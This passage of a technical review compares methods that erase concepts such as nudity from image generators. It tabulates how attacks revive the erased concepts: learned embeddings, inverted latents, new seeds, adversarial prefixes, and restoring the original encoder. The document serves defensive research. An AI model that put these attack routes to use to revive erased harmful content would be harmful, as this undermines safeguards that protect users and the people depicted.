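- **An altered trajectory.** The software adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that generation wanders more widely. The researchers ran this several times and kept the image closest to the concept.
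- **Classifier guidance.** A small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in half-finished latents, steers each step towards it.

The table gives the percentage of images in which an image classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Concept's name as prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
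|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods pass the ordinary test in the first column, but UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fail all the others, which is consistent with avoiding the concept rather than removing it. The results for gradient ascent fit removal best. However, it also damaged unrelated concepts the most, so some of its apparent thoroughness may come from general harm to the model.

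The remaining methods resisted some attacks but not others. STEREO resisted learned embeddings and extra noise, but the concept returned in 3.2% of images when the model finished a picture after five steps, and in 21.2% after ten. Task Vector held up well against learned embeddings, but the model could still fill in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. RECE stopped most adversarial prompts (7.2% succeeded) but not learned embeddings.

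Asking the edited model to finish a picture inflates its scores, because the original model has already put some of the concept into the latent. That isn't enough by itself to produce the concept, since models unlearned by gradient ascent rarely completed it. (The unedited model scored 78.0% on the same test.) The masking test is weaker evidence, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the unmasked part. Lu and colleagues report that classifier guidance revealed traces in models that had resisted their other probes, but some of the direction comes from a classifier trained on the concept rather than from the edited model.

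Adding extra noise is a cleaner test because random noise contains no picture. It brought back the unlearned concept of a church in some cases where both Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. Keeping the best of several runs raises the success rate, but a user who can generate many images can do the same.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what replaced the concept as they strengthened the edit. If a method removes the concept but the prompt still steers the model as before, the model should generate a nearby concept that is still likely. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often produced one consistent replacement, while the two versions of ESD produced varied images. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can also give consistent replacements.

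The researchers conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing it. Their evidence covers 13 concepts, which don't include nudity. They left concepts as abstract as violence outside the study's scope.

### Other inputs than text

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether unlearned concepts can come back through three types of input. These are text prompts (both ordinary ones and adversarial ones made with Ring-A-Bell), learned embeddings, and inverted latents. Inverting a latent means running the generation process backwards from an existing picture to find starting noise that leads to it. Image editors routinely use this technique, and it lets a user supply a concept without naming it.

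The benchmark has two levels of access for embeddings and latents. In the white-box setting, the attacker works on the edited model. In the black-box setting, the attacker works on the original model and then applies the result to the edited one.

Researchers erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler (which includes adversarial training). They then used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of images that contained the target object. The unedited model's rate was 96.1% on ordinary prompts.

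| Input | Model the attacker works on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | None | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | None | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | Edited | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding | Original | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Edited | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Original | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

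Adversarial training protected Receler against adversarial text and partly against learned embeddings, but hardly at all against inverted latents. Even when the prompt named the erased object, which should trigger the defence, inversion on the edited model brought the object back more than half the time with every method.

The black-box scores for learned embeddings are less reassuring than they look, because a small change to the attack can raise them. When Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the reference pictures before learning the embedding, the score rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE. Receler's score barely changed.

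Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept. The embedding results support this well. The latent results are harder to interpret, because a latent inverted from a picture of an airplane already contains most of the airplane. With an empty prompt, the model is largely reconstructing that picture, which a model could do even if it couldn't generate an airplane from scratch. Reconstruction doesn't always succeed, though. With latents from the original model, the object reappeared in 57.3% of cases with ESD and 95.2% with UCE.

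The black-box setting also assumes that the attacker has the unedited model, which they could simply use to generate the harmful images. The threat is realistic mainly where a developer releases only the edited version and the attacker has a similar model to work with. The benchmark used the exact original, which is the best stand-in an attacker could have.

The team's own remedy, IRECE, uses cross-attention during image generation to locate the region of the latent that corresponds to the erased concept, then replaces that region with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, this cut the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, IRECE is separate code that anyone with the weights can leave out.

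### Ordinary random noise

An unlearned concept can come back by chance, without anyone inverting a latent. Image software draws the starting noise at random for each picture, usually from a number called a seed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that a new seed is often enough to bring back nudity.

They generated one image with a fixed seed for each of 200 nudity prompts from the Six-CD benchmark. They excluded the prompts that produced nudity and ran the rest with 20 other seeds, without changing the prompts or optimising the noise. The table shows how often nudity appeared in this second round.

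| Method | Nudity with other seeds | FID (original model: 17.83) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1% | 22.97 |
| ACE | 4% | 18.45 |
| ESD | 7% | 18.49 |
| Receler | 12% | 18.66 |
| MACE | 22% | 18.82 |
| UCE | 25% | 18.12 |
| EAP | 25% | 16.70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 55% | 17.71 |

SalUn's low rate came with the worst FID and the lowest CLIP score, 0.200 against 0.247 for the original model.

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that testing with one seed creates an illusion of safety. They are right that one seed is a poor guide to whether a particular prompt is safe, but it gave a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. ESD produced nudity in 14.0% of images with the fixed seed and in 12.75% of the 4,000 images from 20 seeds. The undefended model's results for a given prompt also vary by seed. When one of its prompts happened to produce a harmless picture, other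 seeds gave nudity 70% of the time.

Small rates add up because people generate more than one image. If every prompt had a 7% chance of producing nudity on each attempt, the chance of at least one such image in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. In practice, the risk is probably higher for some prompts than others.

One explanation for why an unlearned concept can come back is that training may miss some of the starting noise that produces it. Developers choose this noise at random, and only some of it leads to the concept, so many training steps use images that were already harmless. They also keep training short, because each extra step can damage the model's other abilities.

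Their fix, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates images from 20 candidate starting points, and a classifier gives each one a score A between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept. Each candidate's unlearning loss then gets the weight

wᵢ = Aᵢ / (mean of A + γ)

where γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four candidates scored 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean would be 0.25 and the weights about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. In practice the software trains on only the four highest-scoring candidates out of 20.

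The rate of nudity under other seeds fell from 7% to 2% for ESD, from 4% to 0.5% for ACE, from 12% to 6% for Receler and from 25% to 10% for EAP. FID improved for ESD and Receler and worsened for ACE and EAP. The evaluation used a different nudity detector from the one that guided training, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned to evade the training detector. Human ratings of 2,000 images per method also agreed closely with the automatic results.

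The fix applies only to methods that train in repeated steps, so it can't be added directly to UCE. Komaei Koma and colleagues also describe their result as a consistent reduction rather than a guarantee, because a finite sample of noise can't rule out rare starting points that still produce the concept.

### Training on pictures instead of words

If concepts come back because unlearning edits the model's response to words, one answer is to change how the model turns noise into a picture. DUO does this by learning from pairs of unsafe and safe images. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the prediction that the model makes with no prompt.

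VisualErase needs pictures that show the concept, each paired with an edited version that doesn't. For nudity, an image-editing model adds clothing to the exposed areas, and software then restores every other pixel from the original. For Van Gogh, the editing model turns the painting into a realistic scene with the same layout. For the singer Taylor Swift, it replaces her face with an invented one.

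Training adds noise ε to the source latent z_src in the usual way, giving zₜ. The trainer then works out which noise prediction would make the model recover the edited picture, z_ref, from that noisy source:

target = (zₜ − √αₜ · z_ref) / √(1 − αₜ)

As an example, suppose one number in the latent has αₜ = 0.64, z_src = 1.0, z_ref = 0.5 and ε = 0.3. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.98. An ordinary model should predict the true noise, 0.3, which leads back to the source value of 1.0. The new target is (0.98 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 ≈ 0.97, and a model that predicts it ends at 0.5, the value in the edited picture. Training moves the model's predictions towards this target, both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on the edited pictures close to those of the original model.

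Xiang and colleagues compared versions of the method on Van Gogh's style, using an attack called TINA+ that relies on inversion and no text:

| What they trained | TINA+ success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the caption only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Prediction with the empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus the term that preserves other abilities | 0% | 14.7 |

This is good evidence that training on pictures isn't enough if the training acts only through the prompt. It also matters which weights are trained. When the team used the full objective but trained only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which are the ones UCE edits, TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time.

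The finished VisualErase method held the attack success rate to 0% for Van Gogh under all seven attacks tested, six of which use altered prompts or embeddings. Under TINA+, the rates for the other defences ranged from 46% for STEREO to 74%, compared with 76% for the undefended model. The highest rate for VisualErase was 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1%, a single image, for nudity. The quality of other images fell modestly, with FID rising from 14.0 to 14.7 for Van Gogh and to 15.5 for nudity.

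The nudity result depends heavily on who is judging. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged blurred images, male torsos and even armour, so they built a stricter evaluator around a vision-language model, which counts an attack as successful only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. They also report the NudeNet scores:

| Attack on the nudity-erased model | Stricter evaluator | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
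| TINA+ | 0% | 19.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 0% | 30.5% |

By NudeNet's count, VisualErase was still far ahead of the other methods against TINA+, where the next best scored 73.7%, but it was behind STEREO (25.4%) and SalUn (13.4%) against UnlearnDiffAtk. On 83 labelled images, the stricter evaluator flagged no images wrongly but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, so it probably understates how often attacks succeed. VisualErase also sometimes produces a blur like a censor's mark instead of clothes, and the evaluator counts that as a success for the defence.

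Xiang and colleagues also tested only one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and erased only one painter, one celebrity and nudity. They tried erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, but gave no success rates because the classifier mistook fishing scenes and other fish for tench. They didn't test violence, where the harmless counterpart of a picture is less obvious than it is for a nude. The same team designed both TINA+ and the defence that does best against it, so attacks from other researchers would be a stronger test.

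### Is "forgotten" the right word?

ESD and UCE are more accurately described as suppressing a concept than unlearning it. The concept comes back with a learned embedding, a little extra noise or another seed, so most of the ability to draw it must still be in the weights. The case for removal is stronger for gradient ascent and VisualErase, but no experiment can show that nothing is left, because a failed attack is evidence only about that attack. Lu and colleagues offer a proof sketch that extra noise gives an erased concept some chance of returning, but it assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is the point in dispute. In the published version, they say only that lowering a concept's likelihood "potentially" removes it entirely.

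A company that runs the model on its own servers might reasonably care only about the images it produces. Users can't supply embeddings or latents unless the company lets them, though they can always ask for another picture. What the model retains matters more once the weights are public, because people can also train the model further. Weng and colleagues cite work in which a few example pictures were enough to revive an erased concept. That is a serious weakness in a defence, but it is weaker evidence that the model hadn't forgotten the concept, since people also use a few pictures to teach these models faces and objects they have never seen.

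## How does adversarial training work on an image generator?

Plain unlearning trains a model on very few inputs, often a single word, and the concept comes back through inputs not used in training. Adversarial training also trains the model on inputs designed to bring the concept back. People also use the name for training on a fixed list of prompts, which is simpler and takes less computation than generating a new attack at every step, and has worked just as well in some tests.

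### Training on a fixed list of prompts

A training list could consist of attack prompts that have already worked against some model. Two methods from 2025 instead train on unsafe prompts in plain language, which are easier to collect, and keep the attack prompts for testing. A developer could add known attack prompts to either method's training list without changing the method.

Both change only the text encoder. If the encoder turns "a naked woman" into the embedding of something else, the denoiser will draw something else.

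Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, use a loss with two parts. One keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were, and the other moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their old positions:

loss = (average distance between new and old embeddings of safe prompts) + λ · (average |cosine similarity| between new and old embeddings of unsafe prompts)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. Because of the absolute value, the loss is lowest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt is perpendicular to the old one. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.2, the loss starts at 0.2, because no safe prompt has moved and every unsafe prompt has a similarity of 1. If training brings the similarity down to 0.1 and moves the safe prompts by 0.05 on average, the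 loss falls to 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Hu and colleagues chose a measure of direction after an experiment in which they changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts by a fixed amount, either rotating or lengthening them. Rotation removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts from the resulting images, while lengthening removed 35.7%.

For training, they took 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from nearly eight million that users had posted on Civitai, a prompt-sharing site. Each prompt has an unsafety rating from 0 to 32. They treated ratings of 1 or below as safe and ratings above 8 as unsafe, then used a text classifier to remove doubtful cases.

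On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed 98.4% of exposed body parts under SneakyPrompt, 100% under Ring-A-Bell and 99.2% under MMA-Diffusion. AdvUnlearn, which generates attacks during training, removed 92.5%, 99.7% and 98.9%. The methods differed much more on harmless COCO captions, where Hu and colleagues measured an LPIPS difference from the original model's images of 0.218 for SafeText and 0.512 for AdvUnlearn. SafeText's advantage there is partly expected, because its loss directly rewards leaving safe prompts alone. The attacks were also fairly weak. SneakyPrompt queries the defended model, but Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion work on a stand-in text encoder, and no attack in the comparison used the defended model's internals.

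SafeText moves unsafe prompts away from their old positions but doesn't set a destination. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, give each unsafe prompt its own target. They call the method Distorting Embedding Space, or DES. It uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of an existing dataset, CoPro. Before training, the software prepares the targets:

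1. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar.
2. It subtracts a fixed amount of the "nudity" direction from that safe embedding, because even the least similar safe embeddings still pointed slightly towards "nudity".

Training then combines three terms. In the formulas, a tilde marks an embedding from the encoder in training, and the others come from the original encoder:

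L_unsafe = 1 − cos(ũ, t)

L_safe = [1 − cos(s̃, s)] + [1 − cos(s̃ + α·n, s)]

L_nudity = 1 − cos(ñ, e)

Here u is an unsafe prompt, t its target, s a safe prompt, n the "nudity" direction, α a scaling factor and e the embedding of an empty prompt. L_unsafe pulls each unsafe prompt to its target. L_nudity trains the encoder to treat the word "nudity" as meaningless, which is meant to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell that extract the concept from the encoder and add it to other prompts. In the total loss, L_safe has a weight of 0.3 and the other two terms have weights of 0.7 each.

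The second bracket in L_safe is designed to make the penalty larger for safe prompts that have little to do with nudity than for those close to it, so borderline prompts get less protection.

Ahn and Jung tested DES with ready-made adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder. One set of prompts came from Prompting4Debugging (P4D), an attack that searches for text to make a defended model predict the same noise as the original model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

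| Source of the prompts | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, DES | FLUX.1, original | FLUX.1, DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 45.16% | 0.00% | 37.10% | 8.06% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.93% | 0.40% | 36.40% | 6.60% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 0.93% | 88.79% | 11.21% |
| P4D | 94.93% | 0.74% | 63.24% | 9.56% |

The average for FLUX.1 with DES is 8.86%, although the paper's abstract gives 9.47%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44, but the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52.

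The more demanding test was UnlearnDiffAtk, run directly against each defended model. The attack succeeded 18.31% of the time against DES and 19.72% against AdvUnlearn. These percentages match 26 and 28 successes out of 142, the usual number of nudity prompts in this test, so the two methods performed about equally well. The test doesn't show the advantage expected from including an attacker in training.

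Ahn and Jung suggest that adversarial prompts end up in the same region of the embedding space as plainly worded unsafe prompts, so moving that region moves both. Their measurements support this, as the embeddings of adversarial prompts pointed towards "nudity" before training and away from it afterwards. However, both comparisons with AdvUnlearn come from the developers of the competing method, and a test by an outside team would carry more weight.

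DES also reduced harmful images other than nudity. When it was trained on another 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal acts, with "nudity, blood, politics" in place of "nudity", the share of I2P images that Q16 flagged in ordinary use fell from 30.06% to 1.88%. AdvUnlearn scored 5.13% in the same comparison, but its FID and CLIP score are identical to those of its nudity model, which suggests that it had not been trained on the other themes.

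### AdvUnlearn: a new attack at every step

Zhang and colleagues write the game between attacker and defender as two nested problems:

choose θ to minimise ℓ_defence(θ, c\*)

where c\* is the prompt that minimises ℓ_attack(θ, c′), among prompts c′ close to the target concept

"Close" means the attacker may change only a few of the prompt's tokens (the words or pieces of words that the text encoder reads) or make a small change to their embeddings. The problems are nested because the best attack c\* depends on the current weights θ, so the attacker has to search again after every update.

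The attacker wants the defended model to behave as the original did when asked for nudity:

ℓ_attack = ‖ε_new(zₜ, c′, t) − ε_old(zₜ, c, t)‖²

Here c is the target concept and ε_old is the frozen original model. A low value means the attacker has found a prompt that restores the old behaviour.

The defender applies ESD's loss, which trains the model away from a concept, to the attacker's prompt instead of the plain word. It also has a second term for harmless prompts r:

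ℓ_defence = ℓ_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ · average of ‖ε_new(zₜ, r, t) − ε_old(zₜ, r, t)‖²

This retain term penalises any change in how the model responds to harmless prompts, and γ sets its importance.

In classic adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here the attacker's and defender's losses serve different aims, so Zhang and colleagues need the more general two-level form.

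Each training iteration on nudity runs as follows:

1. The software creates a random embedding for one extra token and places it in front of the prompt "nudity". This prefix doesn't have to match any real word.
2. It takes 30 small steps, adjusting the prefix each time to lower the attack loss. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. It computes the ESD loss for the finished prompt, prefix included.
4. It draws five harmless prompts at random from a retain set of 243 and computes the retain term, with γ = 0.3.
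5. It updates the weights once, using the sum of the two terms.

Training repeats this 1,000 times, so the attacker takes 30,000 steps in total and the defender 1,000.

Suppose that, for one number in the noise prediction, the original model gives 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity". Earlier training has already lowered the new model's prediction for "nudity" to −0.1. The attacker starts with a random prefix that raises this to 0.0, so the attack loss is (0.0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. After 30 steps, the prefix gives 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.01, so the new model's prediction is again close to the original's.

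The defender then computes ESD's target, which is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1 if the original model also predicts 0.5 for the prefixed prompt and η = 1. The ESD loss is (0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.25. If the five harmless prompts have an average squared change of 0.01, the retain term adds 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The update therefore mostly trains the model to resist the new prefix, and only slightly pushes it towards its original behaviour on other prompts. The next iteration starts the search again from a new random prefix.

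### What each part of AdvUnlearn contributes

Zhang and colleagues built the method in stages and tested each stage on unlearning nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured attack success rate (ASR) with UnlearnDiffAtk and FID on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

| Part of the model trained | Attacks during training | Retain prompts | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | No | 100% | 16.70 |
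| U-Net (plain ESD) | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Adding attacks to ESD without any other change cut the ASR by about 30 percentage points but badly damaged ordinary images. ESD's loss covers only the concept being erased, so it does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. Each new attack also extends the training to more inputs, which changes more of those abilities along with the concept.

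The retain term repaired most of that damage, but on the U-Net it also removed about 70% of the gain in robustness. γ sets the balance between the two terms. In the text-encoder version, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise between CLIP score and ASR, the same two measures they report, so the 21.13% ASR in the table may be slightly optimistic.

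The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as their weight. Zhang and colleagues made them by putting the names of object classes into "a photo of", and then asked a language model to remove any that might lead to sensitive images. They compared two sources of names:

| Source of the object names | ASR, unfiltered | ASR, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.41% | 45.07% |
| COCO | 38.03% | 21.13% |

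FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34 in all four cases. The filter helps because a retain prompt trains the model to keep behaving as before, so a prompt close to nudity, such as one about revealing clothes, preserves some of what the defender is trying to remove. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why COCO did so much better than ImageNet, and a developer erasing another concept would probably have to find a good retain set by trial and error.

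Moving the training from the U-Net to the text encoder made the largest difference, cutting the ASR from 64.79% to 21.13% and slightly improving FID. Zhang and colleagues tried the text encoder partly because it has fewer parameters, so training converges faster. They also cite earlier research which found that the parts of the model that control particular visual features are concentrated there. The move probably also helped because every text prompt passes through the encoder, so a change there affects whatever the denoiser receives, while the U-Net has to handle each unwanted embedding as it arrives.

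Training more of the encoder's layers kept lowering the ASR for nudity, but for objects and artistic styles, training only the first layer was enough. With the full method, ASR was 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD.

In the last row of the table, plain ESD on the text encoder let through only 3.52% of attacks, the lowest rate in the comparison, but its FID of 59.10 shows that the model had lost much of its ability to draw properly. Zhang and colleagues dropped two other methods from the comparison because their images were poor. One of these, EraseDiff, had an ASR of 2.11% and an FID of 233.31, and produced much the same picture whatever the prompt.

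The same row suggests that the text encoder resists attacks well even without adversarial training, so AdvUnlearn's low ASR of 21.13% may be partly due to the choice of component. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a text encoder trained with retain prompts but no attacks, which would test this directly. There is indirect evidence that the attacks help, since a weaker attacker in training produced a weaker defence. Cutting the attacker from 30 steps to one, which makes training much faster, raised the ASR to 28.87% and FID to 19.92.

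The form of the attack used in training matters too. Besides placing the learned embedding in front of "nudity", Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the word with it, which gave an ASR of 36.63%, and adding it to the word's own embedding, which gave 45.07%. The prefix version may have done best partly because UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack used in the test, also places extra tokens in front of the prompt.

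Text-encoder training makes images follow their prompts less closely, which FID doesn't capture well. AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while plain ESD on the U-Net lowered it to 0.302. Ahn and Jung show examples in which AdvUnlearn left out a bathroom that the prompt asked for and produced an unrelated picture when asked for the actor Tom Holland. Hu and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn changed images about as much as ESD did on COCO captions, but on safe prompts from Civitai it had the worst FID of the seven defences, 84.3 against 55.8 for ESD. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and much of the damage may fall on the kinds of prompts that users actually write.

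A trained encoder can also protect other models that use the same type. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into three related models without further training:

| Model | ASR with its own encoder | ASR with the AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

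Protection was strong on the nearly identical model and much weaker on the two that differ more. Because the encoder is easy to swap, anyone can also remove the defence when the weights are public by putting the original encoder back.

### RACE and Receler: attacks on the U-Net

Like AdvUnlearn, *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) combines ESD with attacks. Kim and colleagues looked for an attack that needed little enough computation to run at every training step. Other attacks optimise over many denoising steps. Because a diffusion model can classify an image from its noise prediction at a single denoising step, Kim and colleagues reasoned that one step might also be enough to find an attack. They confirmed this on a model from which ESD had erased nudity.

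RACE adds a small change δ to the embedding of the target concept, with no number in it allowed to move by more than 0.1. At a randomly chosen step t, the software adjusts δ so that the defended model removes noise from a partly drawn picture of the concept more accurately. The trainer then applies ESD's loss to the altered embedding:

‖ε_new(zₜ, c + δ, t) − target(c)‖²

Only the model being trained receives the altered embedding, while the target still uses the plain concept c. When Kim and colleagues used the altered embedding for both, FID was 33.12 instead of 25.16, and 8% of ordinary I2P nudity prompts still produced nudity instead of 5%. RACE needs no outside prompts or images, because it starts from the concept's name and generates everything else. It also has no retain set, and its effect on image quality is much like that of the early version of AdvUnlearn, which had none either.

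| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |

This test again used UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack. RACE did well on a painter's style, moderately on nudity and poorly on violence and illegal acts, even though the images got worse in every case. An attack that searches close to one word suits a concept that the word captures well. "Violence" covers scenes with little in common, and many of them may lie too far from the word for a small δ to reach.

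Kim and colleagues tried one change to improve image quality and another to improve robustness. Penalising changes to the weights improved FID only from 25.16 to 24.42 and raised the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity from 47% to 62%. Erasing "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" as well lowered the ASR by just one point and worsened FID to 30.97.

Receler, first published as a preprint in 2023, applies adversarial training to adapters, which are small modules added to the U-Net, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This seems to preserve the quality of ordinary images better. In a later comparison in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Receler had an FID of 17.26 after erasing nudity, close to the original model's 16.7, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it 64.79% of the time.

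### AEGIS: attacking the target as well

Li and colleagues argue that these methods address only half the problem. AdvUnlearn and RACE search for better attack prompts, but they still erase a concept by steering the model away from one hand-picked word. Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for five related words. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Even without an attack, 20.42% of the prompts in their test set produced nudity.

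AEGIS therefore replaces the word "nudity" in ESD's target with a learned embedding, c′. The software searches for a c′ whose prediction in the original model is close to both the original model's and the current model's predictions for "nudity". Li and colleagues believe that this embedding lies nearer the centre of the whole group of related words. At each training step, the software updates c′ and an adversarial prompt like AdvUnlearn's once each. Using c′ in plain ESD, with no other change, cut the ASR from 76.05% to 26.06%.

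AEGIS also does without retain prompts. It protects other abilities by penalising the distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀, but only when the erasure step would move the weights further away. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_r = θ − θ₀, which records how far the weights have already moved. If the two conflict, meaning that their product ⟨g_e, g_r⟩ is negative, the trainer uses the corrected gradient

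g = g_e − ω · (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

Suppose there are only two weights and the first has already moved by 1, so g_r = (1, 0). Let the erasure gradient be (−3, 2). Training moves against the gradient, so an uncorrected update would push the first weight further from its original value. The dot product of the two vectors is −3, and with ω = 1 the corrected gradient is (−3, 2) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 2). The first weight stays where it is and the second still changes. With ω = 0 there is no correction. AEGIS starts with ω = 0 so that erasure can begin, and raises ω as conflicts appear.

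Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and training only the U-Net:

| Version | ASR (UnlearnDiffAtk) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 |
| Without the learned target | 52.11% | 17.54 |
| COCO retain prompts instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 |
| Without the gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 |
| ω fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 |

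Most of the robustness comes from the learned target. Dropping the retain prompts improved these scores only slightly, but it also means the developer doesn't have to choose those prompts, a choice that greatly affected AdvUnlearn's results. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder, the attack success rate for nudity was 26.76%, about three times as high as on version 1.4.

Li and colleagues' comparisons of AEGIS with rival methods need to be read with care. They trained the U-Net for every method, so the 64.79% ASR they list for AdvUnlearn is for its weaker version. The version that trains the text encoder reached 21.13%. Yet the FID of 19.34 they list beside the 64.79% is the one Zhang and colleagues reported for the text encoder version. In the results for Van Gogh's style, three newer methods, including Receler, have exactly the same ASRs as three older ones under two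 different attacks, which could be a copying error. The tests that remove parts of AEGIS don't depend on those figures, so they are better evidence that the choice of target matters.

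## Does adversarial training hold against attacks it has not seen?

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In adversarial training the examples are attacks, so an overfitted model blocks the attack its developers used in training but fails against a different one.

Early research on image classifiers found that robustness depended on the kind of attack used in training and on how thoroughly developers had searched for attacks. Classifiers trained to withstand a tiny change to every pixel were often still easy to fool with a large change to a few pixels, or by rotating the picture. Developers who saved computation by generating each training attack in a single step sometimes got classifiers that resisted one-step attacks almost perfectly but failed against attacks with more steps.

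The cleanest experiment would fine-tune a generator on prompts from one attack and test it on prompts from another. SafeText and DES come close because they were trained on plainly worded unsafe prompts and tested on ready-made attack prompts. DES blocked nearly all of the attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so training on a fixed list of prompts can protect against wordings that aren't on it. But UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts to the defended model, got through far more often. Ready-made prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the most informative tests let the attacker adapt.

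### New prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished AdvUnlearn model with four attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk adds five tokens to the start of each nudity prompt. PEZ and PH2P search for a whole prompt that matches an example picture. Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), the learned-embedding attack, derives a new "word" from several pictures of the concept and inserts its embedding into prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each erased concept.

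| Erased concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

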